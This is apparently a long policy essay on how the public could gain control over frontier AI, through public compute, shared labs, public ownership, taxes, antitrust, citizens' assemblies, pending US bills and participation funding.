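| Programme | Cost | AI chips | Share of the cost of one gigawatt | Who allocates the computing time |
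|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | None of its own | 0.1% | NSF and the organisations that contribute |
| Horizon, Texas | Over $400 million | 4,000 | 1% | Scientific reviewers |
| JUPITER, the largest EU AI Factory machine | €500 million | About 25,000 | 1.5% | EuroHPC and German research bodies |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | 5,448 | 0.8% | The government and its research funder |
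| One planned EU gigafactory | €4–5 billion, mostly private | At least 25,000 at first | 12–15% | The operator, apart from the public share |
| CalCompute | Not set | None | – | Not decided |

### Who may use public chips

Public chips are scarce too, so someone has to turn applicants away. Lovén argues that public computing moves control over access from capital markets to whoever designs the allocation rules. An academic who could not raise money from investors must now persuade a committee to grant computing time. This is still an improvement if the committee, unlike investors, publishes its rules and has to answer for them.

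Access to Horizon will be tightly rationed. TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025) expects the facility to serve 10,000 to 15,000 people a year, which is more than two users for every AI chip. Reviewers will choose among proposals on merit. Peer review protects good science from political favouritism, but it gives the public no say, and scientists may rank a simulation of galaxies above a test of whether a company's chatbot gives safe medical advice.

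Unusually, three of the 14 members of the consortium that is to design CalCompute must come from labour organisations, and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. These six could press for rules that reserve computing time for research into AI's effects on workers, for example. Academics and technical experts hold the other eight seats, and a citizens' assembly would bring in people who do not represent any organisation.

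Governments can also use allocation rules against their critics. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation. An agency that allocates computing time could cut off a team studying AI-generated propaganda in the same way. Defenders of public compute can reply that companies may already refuse such a team without giving a reason. Several independent funders and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, though a government that controls all their budgets could still do a lot of harm.

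Lovén adds that public compute and open-weight models depend on each other. If a public body only provides access to a closed commercial model, the developer can still change or withdraw the model, and the public body becomes a second gatekeeper. Lovén suggests that public programmes require access to open weights. The further claim that providing one without the other can be worse than providing neither is theoretical, and it assumes that companies will exploit whatever is missing. NAIRR's users would probably disagree, since many could not otherwise have done their research.

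### Apertus and other public models

Switzerland has trained a public model called Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, using the Alps supercomputer, which has over 10,000 Nvidia chips.

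A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of such a model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For the larger Apertus this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3×10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the run would have cost about $12 million. On the earlier assumptions, Horizon could repeat it in about 25 days. So the objection that governments cannot afford to take part holds only for the frontier. Today's public machines are large enough to train useful models and study published ones.

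Money is not the main reason Apertus trails the frontier. On general tests, its larger version did about as well as a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which Meta had published more than a year earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released four months after Apertus, nearly matched GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimates that it took slightly less compute to train than Apertus. Moonshot may have spent much more on experiments, and it had engineers who build models for a living. The comparison supports the objection that public bodies lack the competence to lead. But public bodies do run supercomputers well. More than 125,000 researchers and students have used TACC's machines since 2001.

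The Swiss team also accepted limits that commercial developers often avoid. It left out pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them, even pages gathered before the request. It published the training code and documented the data, so outsiders can check what went into the model, which they can't do with most open-weight models. Researchers made these choices under a board that the Swiss government appoints. Nobody consulted voters, but they can examine the result.

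Other public models have modest budgets. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to OMAI, a project in which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for science. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, has €37.4 million for a family of multilingual models, about a fifth of what Z.ai spent on research compute. A public model can fail if nobody pays for the next version and its users return to commercial models. Nvidia's large share of OMAI's funding also gives a chip supplier some influence over a public project, though the published models would remain available if Nvidia left.

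### A CERN for AI

A group of countries could share the cost. Advocates point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose 25 member states pay according to national income and each have one vote on its council. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a similar laboratory for AI and estimates its cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years. That is about $12–13 billion a year, a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. CERN runs on well over a billion Swiss francs a year, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spends on compute in three months.

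Such a laboratory would give smaller countries a formal vote. A member such as Kenya could help decide what the laboratory trained, whereas it has no vote on an American company's plans. Its citizens would influence the decision indirectly, by electing a government that appoints a delegate to a council. States would also have to agree on who hosts the chips, since the host could seize them or switch them off.

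CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Both rules suit particle physics better than frontier AI. Publishing a model that can find security flaws would give criminals that ability too, while keeping it secret would give up the openness that makes CERN attractive. Governments might also be unwilling to stop their armed forces from using the best model they had paid for.

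Critics fear that another well-funded developer would speed up the race. At the proposed budget, the laboratory would be too small to lead, so companies might hardly react to it, but it would also do little to restrain them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a more drastic arrangement, in which a single international laboratory would do all advanced AI development and governments would forbid it elsewhere. That would end the race if every important country joined and obeyed. It would also put an extraordinary amount of power in one institution, and the United States would have to close the companies that give it its lead.

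Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a looser coalition in which democracies share supply chains and safety research. They say it should aim to shift relative progress without speeding up the overall build-out. It is hard to see how it could do this, because its members gain ground on China only by building faster than China does.

### Public shareholdings

Governments could also own part of the leading AI companies. Senator Sanders's bill would give the public half of the largest American ones. Shares normally carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but frontier developers have separated the two. Anthropic's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold most of the votes on general matters, so they could outvote a public fund that owned all the remaining shares. A law that gave the public half of the profits would leave this voting control in place unless it also changed the voting rights.

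Two deals from 2025 show that a government's control over a company depends little on the size of its stake. The Trump administration put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10% of its shares, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A few months earlier, it had let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on the condition that the government receive a "golden share". The government paid nothing for this share, which lets it veto plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad.

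A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs or releases. But the rights attached to the golden share in U.S. Steel belong to President Trump while he is in office, and Congress has no vote on how he uses them. The deal therefore gave the government control but gave the public little of it. Congress could give the public a larger share by requiring the president to publish his reasons for each decision, or by letting one of its committees overrule him.

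A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a country's citizens, shares the profits from AI with them more reliably than it gives them power over AI. Norway's fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and parliament debates the fund's ethical guidelines. The fund publishes how it will vote before shareholders' meetings, but a holding of that size gives it very little influence over a company's decisions.

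Public ownership could also make governments more lenient towards the industry. If every American received a yearly payment from AI profits, politicians would know that a safety rule that reduced those profits would also reduce voters' payments. The public would then have its own reason to protect investment, which would add to the companies' structural power. A fund that held shares in the whole economy would weaken this incentive, because it would lose less if AI companies did badly.

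### Windfall clauses and compute taxes

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to share extreme profits, which would spread the money without changing who owns the company. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which the company starts paying once its profits pass a certain fraction of the world's economic output. The promise costs little to make, because most companies will never earn that much.

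A clause might take nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. If world output is $120 trillion a year, the two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 0% |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
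| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% |

On this schedule, the clause would matter only if AI made a company richer than any in history. By then the company might be powerful enough to break its promise. OpenAI limited its early investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. The company, or a foundation it sets up, would also decide who receives the windfall money unless the contract gives that choice to a public body.

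A tax is compulsory, and an elected legislature decides how to spend it. Governments could tax chips, computing time or the revenue from each answer a model gives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in autumn 2026, and a 3% tax on that would raise $2.4 billion. That would pay for six machines like Horizon, or about 29% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

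A tax on computing is more likely to discourage investment than the tax on withdrawn profits that Przeworski and Wallerstein recommended, because developers must pay it even when they make a loss. In the data-centre model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the value of an American site rises by about 1.7% for each extra 1% of revenue. If the same ratio holds for lost revenue, a 3% tax on the site's revenue would lower its value by about 5%, nearly as much as a one-year delay would. That would give companies a stronger reason to build elsewhere than losing state tax incentives does.

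Taxing domestic customers' use of models would avoid that problem, since a company can't escape the tax by moving its chips, but it would raise prices for users. A tax on training compute could exempt small runs, so that universities and newcomers paid nothing, and might slow the race a little. Its revenue could pay for public compute, but that programme would shrink if the tax reduced training.

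### Separating cloud companies from model developers

Competition law could make developers less dependent on their rivals. The strictest remedy would forbid a company that rents out computing from owning a model developer or holding a large stake in one. Google would have to give up Google DeepMind, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to give up their stakes in the developers they supply. The remedy would cost the public little directly, and legislatures, competition authorities and courts would decide whether to impose it.

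American officials have abandoned a small version of this. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked a court to make the company sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025. Anthropic had argued that losing Google's support would harm competition. The argument had some force, because Google's guarantees have helped Anthropic borrow for data centres, and a newcomer would find it harder to raise money if the richest technology companies could not invest.

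Railroad law is a precedent for the remedy and shows its weakness. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, to stop them from favouring their own coal mines over competitors' mines. Three years later the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and allowed a railroad to carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. Cloud companies could try to get around a similar rule through long contracts that give them influence over a developer without ownership.

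Separation might not increase the public's influence even if it worked. An independent Google DeepMind would lose access to its parent's cash and would have to raise money from outside investors, who may be more impatient. Having more developers would also increase competition to release models quickly. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and also calls for public research capacity, a voice for workers and easier switching between providers.

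Rules on switching cloud providers are the mildest of these measures. Marciniak notes that several apparently competing models may run on the same cloud, and that customers who have adapted their data and staff to one provider find it expensive to leave. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers for switching. This will help a hospital or a small company more than a frontier developer, which can leave its provider only if another cloud has several hundred thousand chips available.

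## Formal ways for the public to take part in AI decisions

The public could gain more say over AI without buying chips or company shares. Companies can invite ordinary people to help write their models' rules, and legislatures can require companies or regulators to consider public input. Most of these measures cost very little by the standards of frontier AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried

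In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received $100,000 each. One team asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as a plea for advice about an abortion. Participants explained their values to a chatbot, then judged which of several values was wisest in that situation. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if the group had not preferred their own value.

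OpenAI reported in January 2024 that people's opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that the teams it had funded had trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The grants did not commit the company to change anything. In August 2025, it reported on a later exercise in which about 1,000 people around the world judged possible answers from its models. OpenAI then made some changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

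Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on the public's answers. It already used a written "constitution", a list of principles by which a model judges and corrects its own answers during training. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another one:

1. The organisers recruited people who roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region.
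2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions. The organisers kept statements that both groups supported and dropped divisive ones, such as a request that AI give priority to marginalised communities.
4. Anthropic merged similar statements, reworded them as principles and trained a small research model on them. It trained a second model on its own constitution for comparison.

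About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clause from it, on respect for people with disabilities, was used to train a model that the company released.

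The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, criticises both companies for choosing the question themselves. OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy rather than how to develop its systems democratically. Participants in both exercises could only advise. The institute adds that Anthropic's constitution affects only part of the training, so the public had to accept the rest of the model as it was. It also sees some of the statements, such as "AI should be more convenient", as a sign that the organisers had told participants too little about language models.

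That last complaint seems fair. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, so a typical person saw about 3% of the statements, and the voting software did not let people reply to one another. But the results are also evidence against the idea that public input makes a model worse. The companies could have afforded to give the public more power but chose not to. OpenAI's ten grants cost $1 million in total, about 0.02% of what it spent on research compute in 2024.

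### Measuring how much power a company gives up

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for judging such exercises. It runs from L0, where an organisation decides alone, to L5, where democratic bodies also control how the process works. They say Collective Constitutional AI is arguably an example of L1 and describe what would have raised it to L2 or L3. The last two rows of the table apply their general definitions to the same case.

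| Level | What the public process does | Collective Constitutional AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Anthropic writes the constitution alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Anthropic edits the public's principles and uses those it likes, as it did in 2023 |
| L2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | Anthropic announces beforehand on what grounds it may merge, change or reject a principle |
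| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Anthropic promises to adopt the result |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | A new panel meets before every major release |
| L5 | Decides when and how such processes take place | Democratic bodies, with checks on one another, decide when panels meet and what they may change |

A higher level is not always better because a binding decision can be bad, so the framework also assesses the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the result and the public's trust in it. Collective Constitutional AI represented Americans fairly well, although people in many other countries also use Anthropic's models. It did worse on informing participants and letting them deliberate.

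Meta's Oversight Board shows why power and quality need separate scores. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are designed to be representative, but they only inform the company's decisions.

Several of the framework's creators work for organisations that run or promote public deliberation, and two worked at Meta, so they have reasons to favour company-run processes. They argue, correctly in the case of frontier developers, that companies can act faster than governments and know more about their own systems. But a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute will find it hard to accept a binding decision that delays a model, and it can easily cancel a process it set up voluntarily.

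### Citizens' assemblies with a right to an answer

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them time to question experts and asks them for recommendations. In spring 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, its government invited 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends. They had far more time to learn about AI than Anthropic's participants, but their recommendations were also only advisory.

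Advice from an assembly is easy to ignore, even after a public promise. In 2019 President Macron gathered 150 French people to propose climate measures and said he would pass their proposals on "without filter". He later rejected some outright, and the government and parliament weakened others.

Belgium's German-speaking region, which has about 80,000 inhabitants, gives its assemblies stronger rights. Under a 2019 decree, a permanent council of 24 people drawn by lot chooses the subjects and convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 residents for each one. Members can be as young as 16 and need not be Belgian citizens. Politicians still make the final decision, but the regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

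A state or national legislature could copy this for AI. Its assembly might consider how much risk developers may take with people who never agreed to it, and regulators would have to reply in public by a fixed date. The permanent council matters most by Dahl's criteria because ordinary residents choose what to discuss, which none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's participants could do.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, doubts that more participation is the right response. He considers participation expensive and would rather make government agencies more democratic. American agencies would first need powers over frontier AI, which three proposals before Congress would give them.

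### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
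| **Sponsors** | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Stage** | Introduced in July, since revised | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| **What the government could block** | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe (July version) | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Release of unacceptably dangerous models, with emergency orders to halt |
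| **Who evaluates models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| **Formal role for the public** | Comments on draft regulations (July version) | None reported | None reported |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the United States approves medicines, because a developer would need permission before every release. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other respects, since officials would test models before a company used them internally and could limit how fast a developer's models improve. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

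The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act in more detail. The Commerce Secretary could stop work on a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding, then for 90 days at a time after a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The summary mentions no similar right for people who think the Secretary should have acted and did not, which would leave them with weaker rights than Americans who lived near a planned reactor had in the 1970s.

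The July version also left a political judgement to private organisations, which would assess whether a company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a useful product may justify. That would be a suitable question for a public hearing or a citizens' assembly.

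People outside government have influenced the bills informally. Trahan said she worked with Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to address its criticisms of an early draft, according to Capitol Releases. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Common Cause and Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and room for stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws, but the revised version does not. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, invites further comments from "experts and safety leaders". Such consultation favours groups with staff in Washington.

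American agencies usually have to publish draft regulations and consider comments from anyone, so the public would probably have some part in carrying out all three bills. It may not have the same part in decisions about a particular model. The Trump administration already limits access to some advanced models, and Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act as a formal version of this approach. In August several senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used for such decisions, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) published by Senator Gillibrand's office. If licences become compulsory, Congress could require the regulator to publish the evidence and hold a hearing before granting one.

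### Paying outsiders to take part

A right to a hearing is worth little to people who can't afford a lawyer, as opponents of nuclear plants discovered. California has dealt with this problem in its regulation of electricity, gas, water and telephone companies since the 1980s. Groups that represent customers can recover the cost of taking part in cases before the state's Public Utilities Commission, under the following rules:

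1. Within 30 days of the first procedural meeting, a group gives notice that it will ask for payment and estimates its costs.
2. It shows that taking part would cause significant financial hardship. A group can do so by showing that each member has little money at stake compared with the cost of the case.
3. It takes part, usually by questioning the company's figures and submitting its own evidence.
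4. Within 60 days of the final decision, it files an itemised claim. The commission pays only if the group made a "substantial contribution", which means that the decision adopted at least part of its facts, legal arguments or recommendations.
5. The commission has 75 days to rule on the claim. It allows no more than the market rate for lawyers and experts with similar experience.
6. The utility pays the award and recovers it from customers through its rates.

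A group can receive several hundred thousand dollars for a major case, and awards total several million dollars a year. This is enough to support permanent specialists. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group in San Francisco, has opposed rate increases for decades with the help of such payments.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, groups receive the money only after the case, which can take years, so a new organisation needs savings or a lender willing to wait. A 2013 state audit found that the commission often missed its deadline for ruling on claims. Second, a group that raises a good argument but loses may get nothing, even if it helps to improve later rules, as some nuclear intervenors did.

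An AI regulator could require developers to pay into a similar fund and give groups part of the money in advance. Giving twenty groups $500,000 each would take $10 million a year. That is about a sixth of what Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI would together spend on federal lobbying in a year at their early 2026 pace, and 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue in the autumn. High capital costs make this remedy easier, because every frontier developer can afford the fee.

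Schemes that pay for public participation need political protection. In 1975 Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission to spend up to $1 million a year helping people take part in its rulemaking. Businesses complained that the money went to their critics. Congress cut the scheme back in 1980 and later abolished it.

### Board seats, disclosure and campaign rules

A law could reserve seats on AI companies' boards for people who represent the public. The US Congress tried this when it subsidised the Union Pacific railroad. It let the president appoint two of the company's directors, and in 1864 it raised the number to five out of twenty. These directors did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which the railroad's insiders overcharged it for construction and sold cheap shares to members of Congress.

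Public directors who hold a minority of board seats can be outvoted at any meeting, and confidentiality rules may stop them from warning anyone. A larger share of seats would help. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Public directors at an AI company would have more influence if a training run or release required their consent, or if they could report dangers directly to a regulator.

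Mandatory disclosure would help people outside the companies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and the results of a yearly audit. They could remove trade secrets and security details first. Assessments submitted to the regulator would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk. The public would learn that an auditor had found a problem, but perhaps not enough to judge how serious it was. That is still better than the White House commitment, under which the auditors report to the companies' own boards. Hashim and colleagues report that officials have given developers until 31 December to hire those auditors.

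Campaign-finance rules would address the industry's election spending. The Supreme Court does not let Congress cap what independent groups spend, so the safest remedy is to tell voters who is paying. California already requires political committees to name their top three large donors in advertisements. A similar federal rule would have shown voters the largest donors behind groups with bland names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC.

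Public funding could also help candidates whom the industry attacks. The House passed a bill in 2019 and 2021 to match small donations to congressional candidates, but the Senate did not pass it. The bill would have matched each donation six to one, up to $200, making a $200 gift worth $1,400. Under such a scheme, about 5,700 supporters giving $200 each could have raised as much as the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. Maine voters instead capped donations to super PACs at $5,000 in 2024, but a federal judge ruled in July 2025 that the cap violated free speech.

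The table shows which of Dahl's criteria each remedy mainly serves, and how the high cost of frontier AI affects it.

| Remedy | Criteria it mainly serves | Effect of high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company-run exercises | Effective participation, weakly | Companies may ignore advice that would delay an expensive model |
| Citizens' assemblies with a right to an answer | Effective participation, enlightened understanding and inclusion; also control of the agenda if members choose the subject | Little |
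| Approval before release, with hearings | Effective participation and control of the agenda | Delay costs developers more, so they will resist harder |
| Payment for outside groups | Effective participation | Developers can easily pay |
| Public seats on boards | Control of the agenda, partly | Directors face pressure to recover the investment |
| Mandatory disclosure | Enlightened understanding | Outsiders may lack the compute to check some claims |
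| Campaign-finance rules | Enlightened understanding and effective participation | Companies have more at stake, so they may look harder for loopholes |

### Knowledge, speed and national borders

Critics can object that most people know too little about AI to govern it. Widespread public concern does not show that people have this knowledge. *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Austin cites another in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. A regulator could not use either poll to decide which test result should stop a release.

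However, people need less technical knowledge to decide what risks they will accept than to measure those risks. Juries make similar decisions after hearing experts on both sides. The objection that the public lacks expertise therefore applies mainly to quick online votes, and is a reason to give participants more time and evidence. Legislators are not experts either, and some experts work for companies that profit from the decision.

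Speed is a more serious problem. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $190 million by the time most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

Ball proposes that the government license competing private bodies to oversee developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This might well be faster, but people harmed by such misuse would lose some of their power to sue, and the plan as Ball outlines it gives them no seat on the private bodies in return. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts adopt the idea of independent evaluators but make oversight mandatory.

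An assembly can decide in advance what evidence developers must provide, and officials can then apply that standard to each new model within days. Under Ovadya and colleagues' L4, public processes would also start automatically, which would avoid months of argument over whether to hold one. In an emergency, a regulator could halt a model and hold the hearing afterwards.

National limits are harder to overcome. Kornbluh, who once ran the US government's National AI Office, writes that "no democracy can do this alone" because the companies operate everywhere. Officials at an American hearing could admit testimony from abroad but would have little reason to heed it. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people by lot from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change, which shows that such a body can meet, but no government had to answer it. A treaty could oblige governments to reply to a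 similar assembly on AI, though the United States would have to join for the replies to matter much.

### Compliance costs and small developers

Rules can favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Suppose that audits and reports cost each developer $5 million a year. For a company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test, this would be 1.5% of its yearly development spending. For Anthropic, it would be about 0.01% of its current compute spending. The burden would be heavier for the smaller company, but still small compared with the cost of its chips.

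Ball warns that the problem will grow, because a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover small firms that cannot comply. He would regulate whole companies instead of individual models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly does this. It adds duties as a company's spending rises and requires continuous outside assessment only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion in three years. The office of Congressman Obernolte, who introduced that version, says tying the duties to spending spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

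Exempting small developers also leaves a gap, because the act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5 was probably trained with far fewer, so Moonshot would not have had to publish even a basic safety report on it. Congress could close the gap by letting the regulator also designate models based on their capabilities, as the European Commission can, and by using large developers' fees to pay for small developers' first audits.
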